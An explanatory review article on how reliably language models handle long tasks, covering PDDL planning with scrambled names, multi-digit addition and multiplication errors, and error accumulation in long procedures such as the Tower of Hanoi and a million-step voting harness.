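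Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the language that planning software uses. The prompt also contained a solved example from each of two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt per problem and no tools. The validator VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings.

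Three classical planners served as a comparison, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The best of them, Scorpion Maidu, had won one track of the 2023 competition.

| System | Standard names (of 360) | Random strings (of 360) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
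| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 |

With standard names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the planners. With random strings as names, it solved three fewer than the best planner and more than the other two, which solved 227 and 204. GPT-4.1, a standard model from 2025, solved none of the disguised problems, and GPT-5 came out only a few months later. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains its improvement over GPT-4.1. All the models had the same problems, prompt and validator, so the comparison across generations is fair.

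Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably more intermediate reasoning on the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

### Did the model see through the disguise?

Replacing names with random strings leaves the structure of a problem intact. A model trained on a lot of text about Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, might recognise it from the rules alone and then recall how to solve it. Corrêa and colleagues looked for this in the reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote before answering. Gemini consistently identified four of the eight disguised domains and never identified the other four.

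| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | Scorpion Maidu | Identified in disguise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 | Yes |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor) | 25 | 18 | 21 | Yes |
| Sokoban | 15 | 14 | 22 | Yes |
| Transport (vehicles deliver packages) | 30 | 34 | 33 | Yes |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 44 | 40 | 23 | No |
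| Miconic (a lift carries passengers) | 36 | 35 | 45 | No |
| Rovers (planetary vehicles collect data) | 16 | 15 | 31 | No |
| Spanner (an agent gathers tools and tightens nuts) | 45 | 44 | 30 | No |

With the names scrambled, the model solved seven fewer problems across the four domains it identified (97, down from 104) and seven fewer across the four it did not (134, down from 141). If recognizing the domains had kept its score high, it should have lost much more on the four it did not identify. The results for single domains are noisy because the model had only one attempt per problem. For instance, it solved four more Transport problems with scrambled names, although random strings are very unlikely to have made them easier.

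The evidence about recognition is limited because Gemini's public interface shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, as a later study from Google DeepMind points out. The model may have recognised a domain that the summary didn't mention. Written reasoning also may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research on openly available reasoning models in which 30 to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

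Still, recalling familiar text would not be enough to solve these problems, although familiarity with the type of problem may well help. A model that recognizes a problem as Blocksworld can use a known strategy, such as putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers, as Gemini often did. But it has to apply that strategy to a new arrangement of blocks with meaningless names, sometimes for hundreds of actions, and a single impossible action invalidates the plan.

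### Where models are still weak

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results varied widely between domains, which the overall score doesn't show. In Rovers, it solved 16 of 45 problems with standard names, and the best planner solved 34. In Sokoban, Gemini solved 15 and the best planner solved 22. An agent in Sokoban can push boxes but not pull them, so one push into a corner can make a problem unsolvable. Miconic is easy for classical planners, which solved all 45 problems, but Gemini solved only 36, probably mainly because some of the plans need over a thousand actions.

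The models also use far more computing power. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory to run. For a problem already written in PDDL, a planner is normally the better choice.

**Shortest plans.** Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. The Google DeepMind study, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest one. They built Blocksworld problems in which selected blocks, in different towers, must end up in a single new tower. Their rules for placing these blocks make the length of the shortest plan easy to calculate:

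$$C = \sum_{b} 2\,d(b) + 2(n-1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of selected blocks and $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of block $b$. Moving an obstacle to the table takes two actions, and so does adding a block to the new tower. In one problem, one of the two selected blocks has seven blocks on top of it and the other has three, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

The study's abstract describes "near-perfect precision", but the detailed results are more mixed. In a series of problems with 4 to 220 selected blocks, the model found a valid plan for about 58% and a shortest plan for only 21%. When each tower contained two selected blocks, it found valid plans about as often, but a shortest plan for only 10% of the problems. On these problems, its valid plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary.

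The classical planners in this study did worse, failing at about 25 selected blocks. But they had only 60 seconds per problem, and the problems suit a simple procedure (clear each selected block, then stack them) that a short special-purpose program could follow. The result does not show that language models are better at finding shortest plans in general, a task on which Corrêa and colleagues consider classical planners decisively ahead.

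Bohnet and colleagues also disguised the problems in another way, rewriting them as operations on a graph, with blocks as nodes and the table as the "root", so that nothing in the text suggested towers. Gemini 3 Pro still found shortest plans for some very large problems, but it began to fail earlier. In the series with up to 220 selected blocks, it failed occasionally from around 90 blocks and consistently after 150. The researchers suggest the unusual presentation may be one reason.

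**Reasoning about what can never happen.** A valid plan proves that its goal can be reached, but proving that something is impossible requires checking every state that could arise or finding a rule that excludes it. This may be why o1-preview did so badly on unsolvable problems. *ACPBench Hard* tests this kind of reasoning directly, along with seven other skills, in 1,040 questions from 13 domains. In one type of question, the model must name an action that can never become possible. For example, in a delivery problem where trucks can only drive within their own city, one correct answer is to drive a truck to another city.

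Kokel and colleagues found this the hardest type. GPT-4o answered 1% correctly, o1-preview 12% and the best model, GPT OSS 120B, 13%. Many of the correct answers were simple, such as that nobody can stack a block on itself. On another type, o1-preview listed exactly the actions possible in a given state only 44% of the time, but it was right 89% of the time about what a single action would change.

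These scores probably understate what the reasoning models could do. The experimenters cut off answers at 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT OSS models, which is very little for a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 scored below DeepSeek V3, the standard model it was built from, on six of the eight types.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the same questions to newer open models. The strongest pattern in their results was that larger models, and models that reasoned at length, were better at checking plans and predicting the effects of actions, but hardly better at questions about what is reachable. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B found the first impossible action in a faulty plan 93% of the time, but named an action that could never become possible only 7% of the time. Giving it a complete list of the reachable states raised the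 second figure only to 10%. When the model had to name a fact that could never become true, a related type of question, the list raised its score from 57% to 70%.

The largest model in that study had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest models. Progress on questions about unreachable actions seems to have stalled, but nobody has yet shown this by testing the leading reasoning models with enough tokens to reason.

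### Is planning with scrambled names still a stalled task?

From 2022 to 2024, standard models occasionally solved planning problems with scrambled names but did not do so reliably. Several generations of them solved fewer than 5% of the same 600 problems, although the problems were small and a classical planner solved each in a fraction of a second. Success on PlanBench's problems with ordinary names was also fragile, since a model could solve more than half of those but almost none with scrambled names.

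For small problems like PlanBench's, a reasonable threshold for reliability is solving 95% with the names disguised. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without a planner, solved 97.0% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, averaged over three runs of 50. That is above the threshold, but not by a safe margin, because the grading was inconsistent. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded each answer by comparing it with a reference plan. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the Mystery Blocksworld score varied by six percentage points.

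GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3% of the disguised problems in the same study, but its settings are a more likely cause than the disguise. It also did badly on a delivery domain with ordinary names (49.3%), and it averaged about 28% over four PlanBench domains, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. GPT-5.4 probably ran with little or no written reasoning. If so, success still depends on letting the model reason at length. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate the disguised problems into PDDL for a classical planner, the combined system solved all of them.

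No model is reliable, in the sense used here, on the harder competition problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of 360 (64%). The best classical planner solved 65% within its time limit, so most of that shortfall reflects the difficulty of the problems. Scrambling the names now has a small effect, 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro compared with 41% for DeepSeek-R1 about a year earlier.

Progress on planning with scrambled names is therefore no longer stalled for the best reasoning models. A user can also run a validator on every plan and discard the invalid ones, so occasional failures do much less harm. However, a validator cannot determine whether a valid plan is the shortest or whether a problem has no solution.

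## How reliable is long addition and multiplication without a calculator?

Arithmetic should suit the usual methods of improving models even better than planning does, because a program can generate unlimited new problems and check every answer, and the whole procedure for long multiplication fits on a page. Yet GPT-4o struggled to multiply even four-digit numbers, as the computer scientist Yuntian Deng explained in AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024). For this task, a model counts as reliable at a given number of digits if it gets at least 99% of new random problems right, which is a generous standard because a few lines of code get all of them right.

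### Answering at once, writing out the working, or using a calculator

A model can answer immediately, starting with the first digit of the result, write out its working first, as reasoning models do, or use a calculator or a short program. Results from one setting do not apply to the others.

In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026), Sato asked GPT-5.2 to multiply pairs of whole numbers and reply with only the answer. It got all 15,876 products right for numbers up to 126, but then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. More than a year earlier, Deng had found that o1, which writes out its working, struggled mainly with numbers of more than nine digits.

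Sato calls the largest size at which a model makes no mistakes its "zero-error horizon". This can be low even when average accuracy is high. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, correctly answered 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99, but its horizon was 42. The horizon of the 14-billion-parameter version ranged from 26 to 43 across five wordings of the instruction.

Experimenters often choose how much working a model does. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), for example, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limit of 128 tokens of reasoning and again with a limit of 32,768. A report that gives only the model's name and score omits this setting, which can matter more than which model was tested.

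Access to a calculator removes most errors, but not all of them. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code while it added long numbers. It usually wrote a short Python script and did much better than the other models they tested. Its remaining errors came from not running any code or copying the result incorrectly. Sato points out that a model may also skip the calculator when the numbers are small, which is when a user is least likely to check the answer.

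### Why a middle digit is hard

Long multiplication sorts the products of single digits into columns. For 47 × 86, the work looks like this:

| Column | Products | Carried in | Total | Digit written | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 = 24, 7 × 8 = 56 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

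The answer is 4,042. The units digit depends on one product, the tens digit on three and the hundreds digit on all four, because the carry into each column depends on all the columns to its right.

In general, number the columns from 0 at the right, and let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers. The total in column $k$ is

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1},$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the column before. The digit written is the remainder when $\hat{c}_k$ is divided by 10, and the new carry is the whole-number part of $\hat{c}_k/10$. Two four-digit numbers have 16 products of single digits. The thousands digit of the answer depends on 10 of them, and the next digit on 13.

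Answering immediately is also difficult because a model writes from left to right, while carries move from right to left. To begin 4,042 with a 4, it must already have worked out that the hundreds column comes to 40, including a carry of 8 from the tens column. If the tens column came to less than 80, the carry would be smaller and the answer would begin with a 3. Writing out the working avoids this, since the model can finish the right-hand columns before it writes the answer.

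### Teaching a small model to multiply

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers. Transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which let the model draw on information from earlier positions in the text. Their smaller model had two layers with four heads each. The researchers wrote all numbers backwards, units first, so the model could work out the carry into each digit before writing it.

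Even so, ordinary training on 80,800 questions and answers produced about 1% accuracy. The model got roughly 81% of individual digits right but almost never all eight. It quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, which can usually be estimated from the leading digits of the two numbers. It learned the hundreds later but never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions. Training for over four times as long did not help, and a model with 12 layers did no better.

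Bai and colleagues then had the two-layer model also predict the running sum $\hat{c}_k$ (the "Total" column of the table above) at each digit of the answer, and accuracy rose to 99%. Another method reached 100% by starting with the full written working in the training examples and removing eight tokens of it after each pass through the data, until only the question and the answer were left.

The researchers examined what each attention head drew on to see how the successful models multiplied. In the model that reached 100%, each first-layer head combined one pair of digits and stored the result at an earlier position in the text. Second-layer heads then collected the results needed for the digit being written. For the hundreds digit, these were the three products in that column and those from the columns to its right. The model trained on running sums had a similar arrangement, plus one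 head that drew on all the necessary digits together.

The model that failed had no such arrangement. When the researchers changed a digit on the right of one of the numbers, its predictions for the middle digits of the answer did not change as they should have. Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training produces a solution that is good enough for the easy digits and cannot be improved by small adjustments. A two-layer transformer can evidently multiply four-digit numbers, so the obstacle was what the training rewarded. This fits the multiplication experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues, in which including a minority of worked examples made success possible.

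The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of model size. Bai and colleagues found no gain from increasing the model from 2 layers to 12, but they also cite earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95% accuracy. The experiment is even weaker evidence about commercial models. The University of Chicago news article *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* states that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication, but that had already stopped being true of reasoning models with o1.

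*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that multiplication is hard to learn. It argues that the connections between distant digits come from writing numbers in a single line. If the digits lie on a grid, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. Using such a grid, a model with 321 parameters learned to multiply exactly, including numbers 683 times as long as those in its training. But the paper accepts that the connections are real for a system that reads numbers as a line of text, as language models do.

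Training on worked examples can also make a model worse at multiplication if it already multiplies fairly well. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, trained two Qwen models on about a thousand worked solutions for each of three methods, such as column multiplication or splitting one number into parts. Across 864 comparisons with the original models, 5 answers changed from wrong to right and 230 from right to wrong. Training the models to imitate the style of worked solutions, with no particular method, also made them worse. The researchers suspect that the training disrupted how the models chose a method for each problem.

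### Carry slips and misaligned digits

Addition is simpler, since each column has only two digits and the carry is never more than 1. Bie and colleagues generated 100 random additions for each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked six models for "just the answer". They graded leniently, accepting a reply with several numbers if one of them was correct.

Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most of the models already got a noticeable share of answers wrong at 20 digits. GPT-5 was among the better models, staying above roughly 70% accuracy at every length. Bie and colleagues do not report how much hidden reasoning GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did before replying, so those two may not have answered immediately.

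Most of the errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched those of a shifted sum, which would rarely happen by chance.

A close-carry error occurs in a column whose total, including any carry from the right, is either 9, just too low to carry, or 10, just high enough. In 11 + 19, for instance, the units add up to 10, and a model that misses the carry begins its answer with 2 instead of 3.

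| Model | Errors that were misalignments or close carries | Digits per token | Most common shift in misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | varied |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

These are shares of each model's errors, so they do not rank the models by accuracy. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from misaligning the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, occasionally thousands of digits long.

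The typical shift matches the way each model receives numbers. GPT-5's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, leaving any one or two remaining digits at the end. GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, so that no digits were left over. But leftover digits cannot be the whole explanation, because the models that receive one digit at a time made more misalignment errors overall.

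**Why carries fail near the threshold.** In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the carry errors. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They define the "carry potential" of a position as the digit sum of the column to its right divided by 10, plus that of the next column divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry potential at the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1.

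Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal state varies smoothly with the carry potential, as though the model were estimating 1.51 and then rounding down. If the estimate is slightly noisy, an error is unlikely at 1.51 but quite likely at 0.98 or 1.02. The model's errors did cluster near whole numbers and were typically off by one. When two numbers are added, a column total of 9 puts the carry potential between 0.9 and 1, and a total of 10 puts it between 1 and 1.1. These are the close carries that caused trouble for the larger models. Wen and colleagues could often recover the correct digit from the internal state even when the model wrote the wrong one.

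Adding two random 100-digit numbers produces about 19 close carries, meaning columns that total 9 or 10. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 sum to 9, 9 sum to 8 and 9 sum to 10. About half the columns also receive a carry, so the chance that a column totals 9 is about half of 10% plus half of 9%, or 9.5%. The chance that it totals 10 is the same.

Bie and colleagues tested whether slips at different close carries are independent. They selected problems with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and recorded where the first slip occurred. For several models, especially Gemma 3 27B, the pattern was close to what independent slips would produce. Some other models made fewer slips than expected at the last close carry.

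If the slips are independent, the chance of at least one grows with each close carry, as it does with each step of any long procedure. With a 2% slip rate per close carry, the chance of getting through 19 of them without a slip is $0.98^{19}$, or about 68%.

| Slip rate at each close carry | 10-digit sums | 100-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 68% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 91% | 39% |
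| 0.1% | 99.8% | 98% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 99.98% | 99.8% | 98% |

To be reliable on 100-digit sums, a model must make no more than about one error in every 1,900 close carries. The table's estimates are optimistic because they assume that the model makes no other kind of error. For GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, misaligned digits were a larger problem than carry errors.

**Multiplication errors follow a different pattern.** In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) applied the carry-potential model to 16,991 multiplication problems, asking five small open models for immediate answers. The carry-potential model fitted badly. Products with more carries were harder, but errors did not cluster near whole numbers. One likely reason is that carries can be much larger in multiplication than in addition. In 99 × 99, for example, the carry out of the tens column is 17.

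The wrong answers were usually close. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the problems right, and its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote was still odd or even as it should have been 93% of the time, compared with 44% for random errors. The model seems to track whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than it tracks the digit itself. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this pattern, so it may be specific to the Qwen family.

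*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examined addition with the steps written out. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers became longer, but sums with longer chains of carries were not consistently harder than others of the same length.

### From four digits to twenty

An informal test in *LLM Mental Math* (S. Anand, 2025) shows how quickly multiplication improved once models wrote out their working. The test has seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models got six right, and no model multiplied the two nine-digit numbers correctly. In June 2026, with five attempts at each product, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 all scored 35 out of 35. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 34, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 30 and Amazon Nova 2 Lite 10.

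Part of that improvement may not be real, because the 2025 answer key for the nine-digit product was wrong. Anand had calculated the product in JavaScript, which stores whole numbers exactly only up to about 9 quadrillion. The true product is 121,932,631,112,635,269, more than 13 times that limit, so JavaScript rounded it. A model that gave the exact answer would not have matched the key. Anand corrected the key in 2026 but did not rerun the older models, so this test doesn't show whether any of them gave the right answer.

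The perfect scores also rest on little evidence. A model that multiplies nine-digit numbers correctly 87% of the time has about a 50% chance of getting five out of five. The products have been public since 2025, and their digits mostly run in sequence, which makes them more likely than random numbers to appear in training data.

Balter and colleagues used 10,000 generated problems instead. They measure difficulty by "arithmetic load", the total number of digits in the two numbers multiplied by how many of those digits are not zero. For 47 × 36 the load is 4 × 4 = 16. Two four-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 64, and two five-digit numbers have a load of 100. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, and those curves imply the following success rates for typed numbers without zeros:

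| Model | 2 × 2 digits | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 91% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 90% | 21% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.8% | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.98% | 99.5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.6% | 97% | 72% | 8% |

The curves are approximate, but every model in the table gets much worse between three and five digits. The decline is surprisingly similar for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which are several generations apart. GPT-4o's success rate drops to half at a load of 53, and GPT-5.4's at 69. For numbers without zeros, that is an improvement from about 3.6 digits to 4.1.

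Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to a load of 100. When Balter and colleagues tested it on higher loads, its accuracy began to fall only at about 360 (for example, 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970). It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as any other model and took over an hour on each set of problems, while the others took minutes. The large difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 therefore probably reflects how much working each did. GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model, scored 30 out of 35 on Anand's test, so the table is not good evidence that GPT-5.4 cannot multiply five-digit numbers.

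Models can fail even when they write out long working. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested addition and multiplication of numbers with up to ten digits, both in ordinary notation and in base 7, where the procedure is the same but the tables are unfamiliar. Some problems went unsolved in all 32 attempts. The models wrote an average of 7,391 tokens per attempt on base-7 multiplication, compared with 2,702 on ordinary addition. The experimenters stopped every attempt at 10,240 tokens, and some models reached that limit every time on numbers of certain lengths, so the failures may make the skill look more fragile than it is.

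The longest recent test is in *Sketchpad* (November 2026). It has 220 problems, 20 at each length, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The best of ten existing models answered 217 correctly, which is a striking result. Sketchpad itself, a small model that carries out single steps while ordinary code arranges the digits and runs the loops, answered all 220, but this is closer to giving a model a calculator than to unaided arithmetic. Nine months earlier, Bie and colleagues had concluded that reliable addition without tools would need new model designs, data and training strategies.

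Long arithmetic is therefore no longer a stalled task for the best models, provided they write out their working. For multiplication, their success rate now falls somewhere beyond ten digits, at a point that varies by model. For addition, it falls only beyond hundreds of digits, if it falls at all in the range tested. When models answer immediately, the limit for multiplication is still three or four digits.

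It is harder to establish whether the best models are reliable. A score of 217 out of 220 is 98.6%, just under the threshold, and it combines easy lengths with hard ones. If all three errors were on the longest products, the model would have solved 17 of those 20. A tester would need about 300 consecutive correct answers at a single length to show with reasonable confidence that a model is at least 99% accurate at that length.

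## Why do long procedures fail when each step is easy?

Long multiplication and updating a ledger line by line both consist of many easy steps. The $p^n$ formula for the chance of finishing such a procedure assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, but real models' errors often cluster or become more common as the work goes on. A model counts as reliable on long procedures of a given length if at least 95% of its runs at that length contain no error.

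### Errors that follow errors

Sinha and colleagues designed the main task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to require no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The researchers scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong.

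The first models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer immediately. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. The models were also almost perfect at lookup alone and at addition alone, so the difficult part was doing both while keeping track of the total.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation grew, which the formula does not allow for. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even after a history with no errors, the models did worse than on the first turn, so length alone reduces accuracy. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.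 They explain that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

Self-conditioning cannot explain why error-free runs are rare, because before the first mistake the history contains no errors to imitate. It can affect the steps after that mistake, which matters especially in work where an early slip could still be repaired. The researchers also read notes on failed agent runs from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures looked similar. In one such failure, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough because it is often debatable whether a given step was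 a mistake.

Writing out reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models. At turn 100, they were about as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, and their reasoning also did not refer back to earlier answers. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn worked less well, because the checking took up space in the context (the text a model can draw on at once) and introduced new mistakes.

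The researchers then gave models a whole list of words in a single turn and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. The reasoning models did far better. The last two columns of the table apply the $p^n$ formula to their results.

| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied errors | Implied length at 95% success |
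|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 steps | 500 words |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 steps | 99 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 steps | 88 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 steps | 28 words |

A model can add a list of numbers in any order, so this version is less strictly step-by-step than the first. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, where order matters, and written reasoning again made a large difference.

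### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long procedures concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks to another peg, the player moves the top $n-1$ out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a total of $2^n-1$.

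In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on this and three other puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves), and with a few more they almost never succeeded. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The group concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises to harder problems.

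Lawsen (2025) soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's most damaging point was that Apple had scored models as failing unsolvable versions of River Crossing, another of the puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, and there is no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. Apple's revised paper includes only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The main result for River Crossing still stands, because the models were already failing at three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

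Lawsen also argued that the models hit limits on output length. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and Apple has since dropped the puzzles with more than 12. But Lawsen accepted that most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit, and suggested that they chose to cut their answers short. One output broke off with the explanation "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can't fully explain the failures either, because Shojaee and colleagues found that with ten disks, which need 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100.

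Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, though there were only a few trials. The models could evidently state the method, but Apple had tested a different ability, carrying it out by hand.

The $p^n$ formula accounts for much of the collapse, since a small, steady error rate can produce what looks like a sudden breakdown. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate. A model that solves 90% of four-disk puzzles should solve about 81% with five disks, 66% with six, 43% with seven, 18% with eight and 3% with nine. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% with eight disks and collapsed at nine. With about 25 attempts at each size, a 3% success rate usually produces one success or none. An 18% success rate over 255 moves also implies about one error in 150 moves. At that rate, half of all long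 attempts would contain a mistake within about the first 100 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues reject random sampling as the cause, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they always took its most probable token. But that setting removes only the random choice between tokens, and the most probable token can still be wrong. Two of their other findings are harder to reconcile with a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10. In River Crossing, it went wrong after about four moves, far too soon for small errors to have built up. Finding a legal move is harder in that puzzle, so the model probably failed at planning.

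A later experiment on the Tower of Hanoi itself supports the explanation that small errors accumulate. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) labelled ten disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would not help, and supplied an explicit rule for choosing each disk. (The position of the last 1 in the move's number, written in binary, gives the disk to move.) Accuracy fell as the models had to list more moves, and the decline fitted a curve derived by assuming that small random errors accumulate.

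### A million moves without a mistake

If small errors are the problem, a harness that corrects each one before the next move should solve it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without written reasoning, and made a fresh call to it for every move. Each prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position.

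Because no call includes the earlier history, self-conditioning cannot occur. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the same kind of isolation as a baseline method on the Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, likewise notes that it stops errors from building up through the context. One wrong position would still ruin everything after it, so Meyerson and colleagues added a vote. For each move, the harness collected answers until one of them led every other by $k$ votes. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

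$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, about the rate measured in short replies. If the harness requires a lead of three votes, it picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves and solves the whole puzzle 99.9% of the time. With a lead of two, it picks a wrong move about once in a million and solves the puzzle only 35% of the time. Without voting, a typical run would go wrong within about the first thousand moves.

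These figures assume that repeated attempts at the same move fail independently, which was nearly true. In two passes over 10,000 randomly chosen positions, the model never got the same position wrong twice, though one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. The harness also discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because about one in ten long replies was wrong. With a required lead of three votes, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

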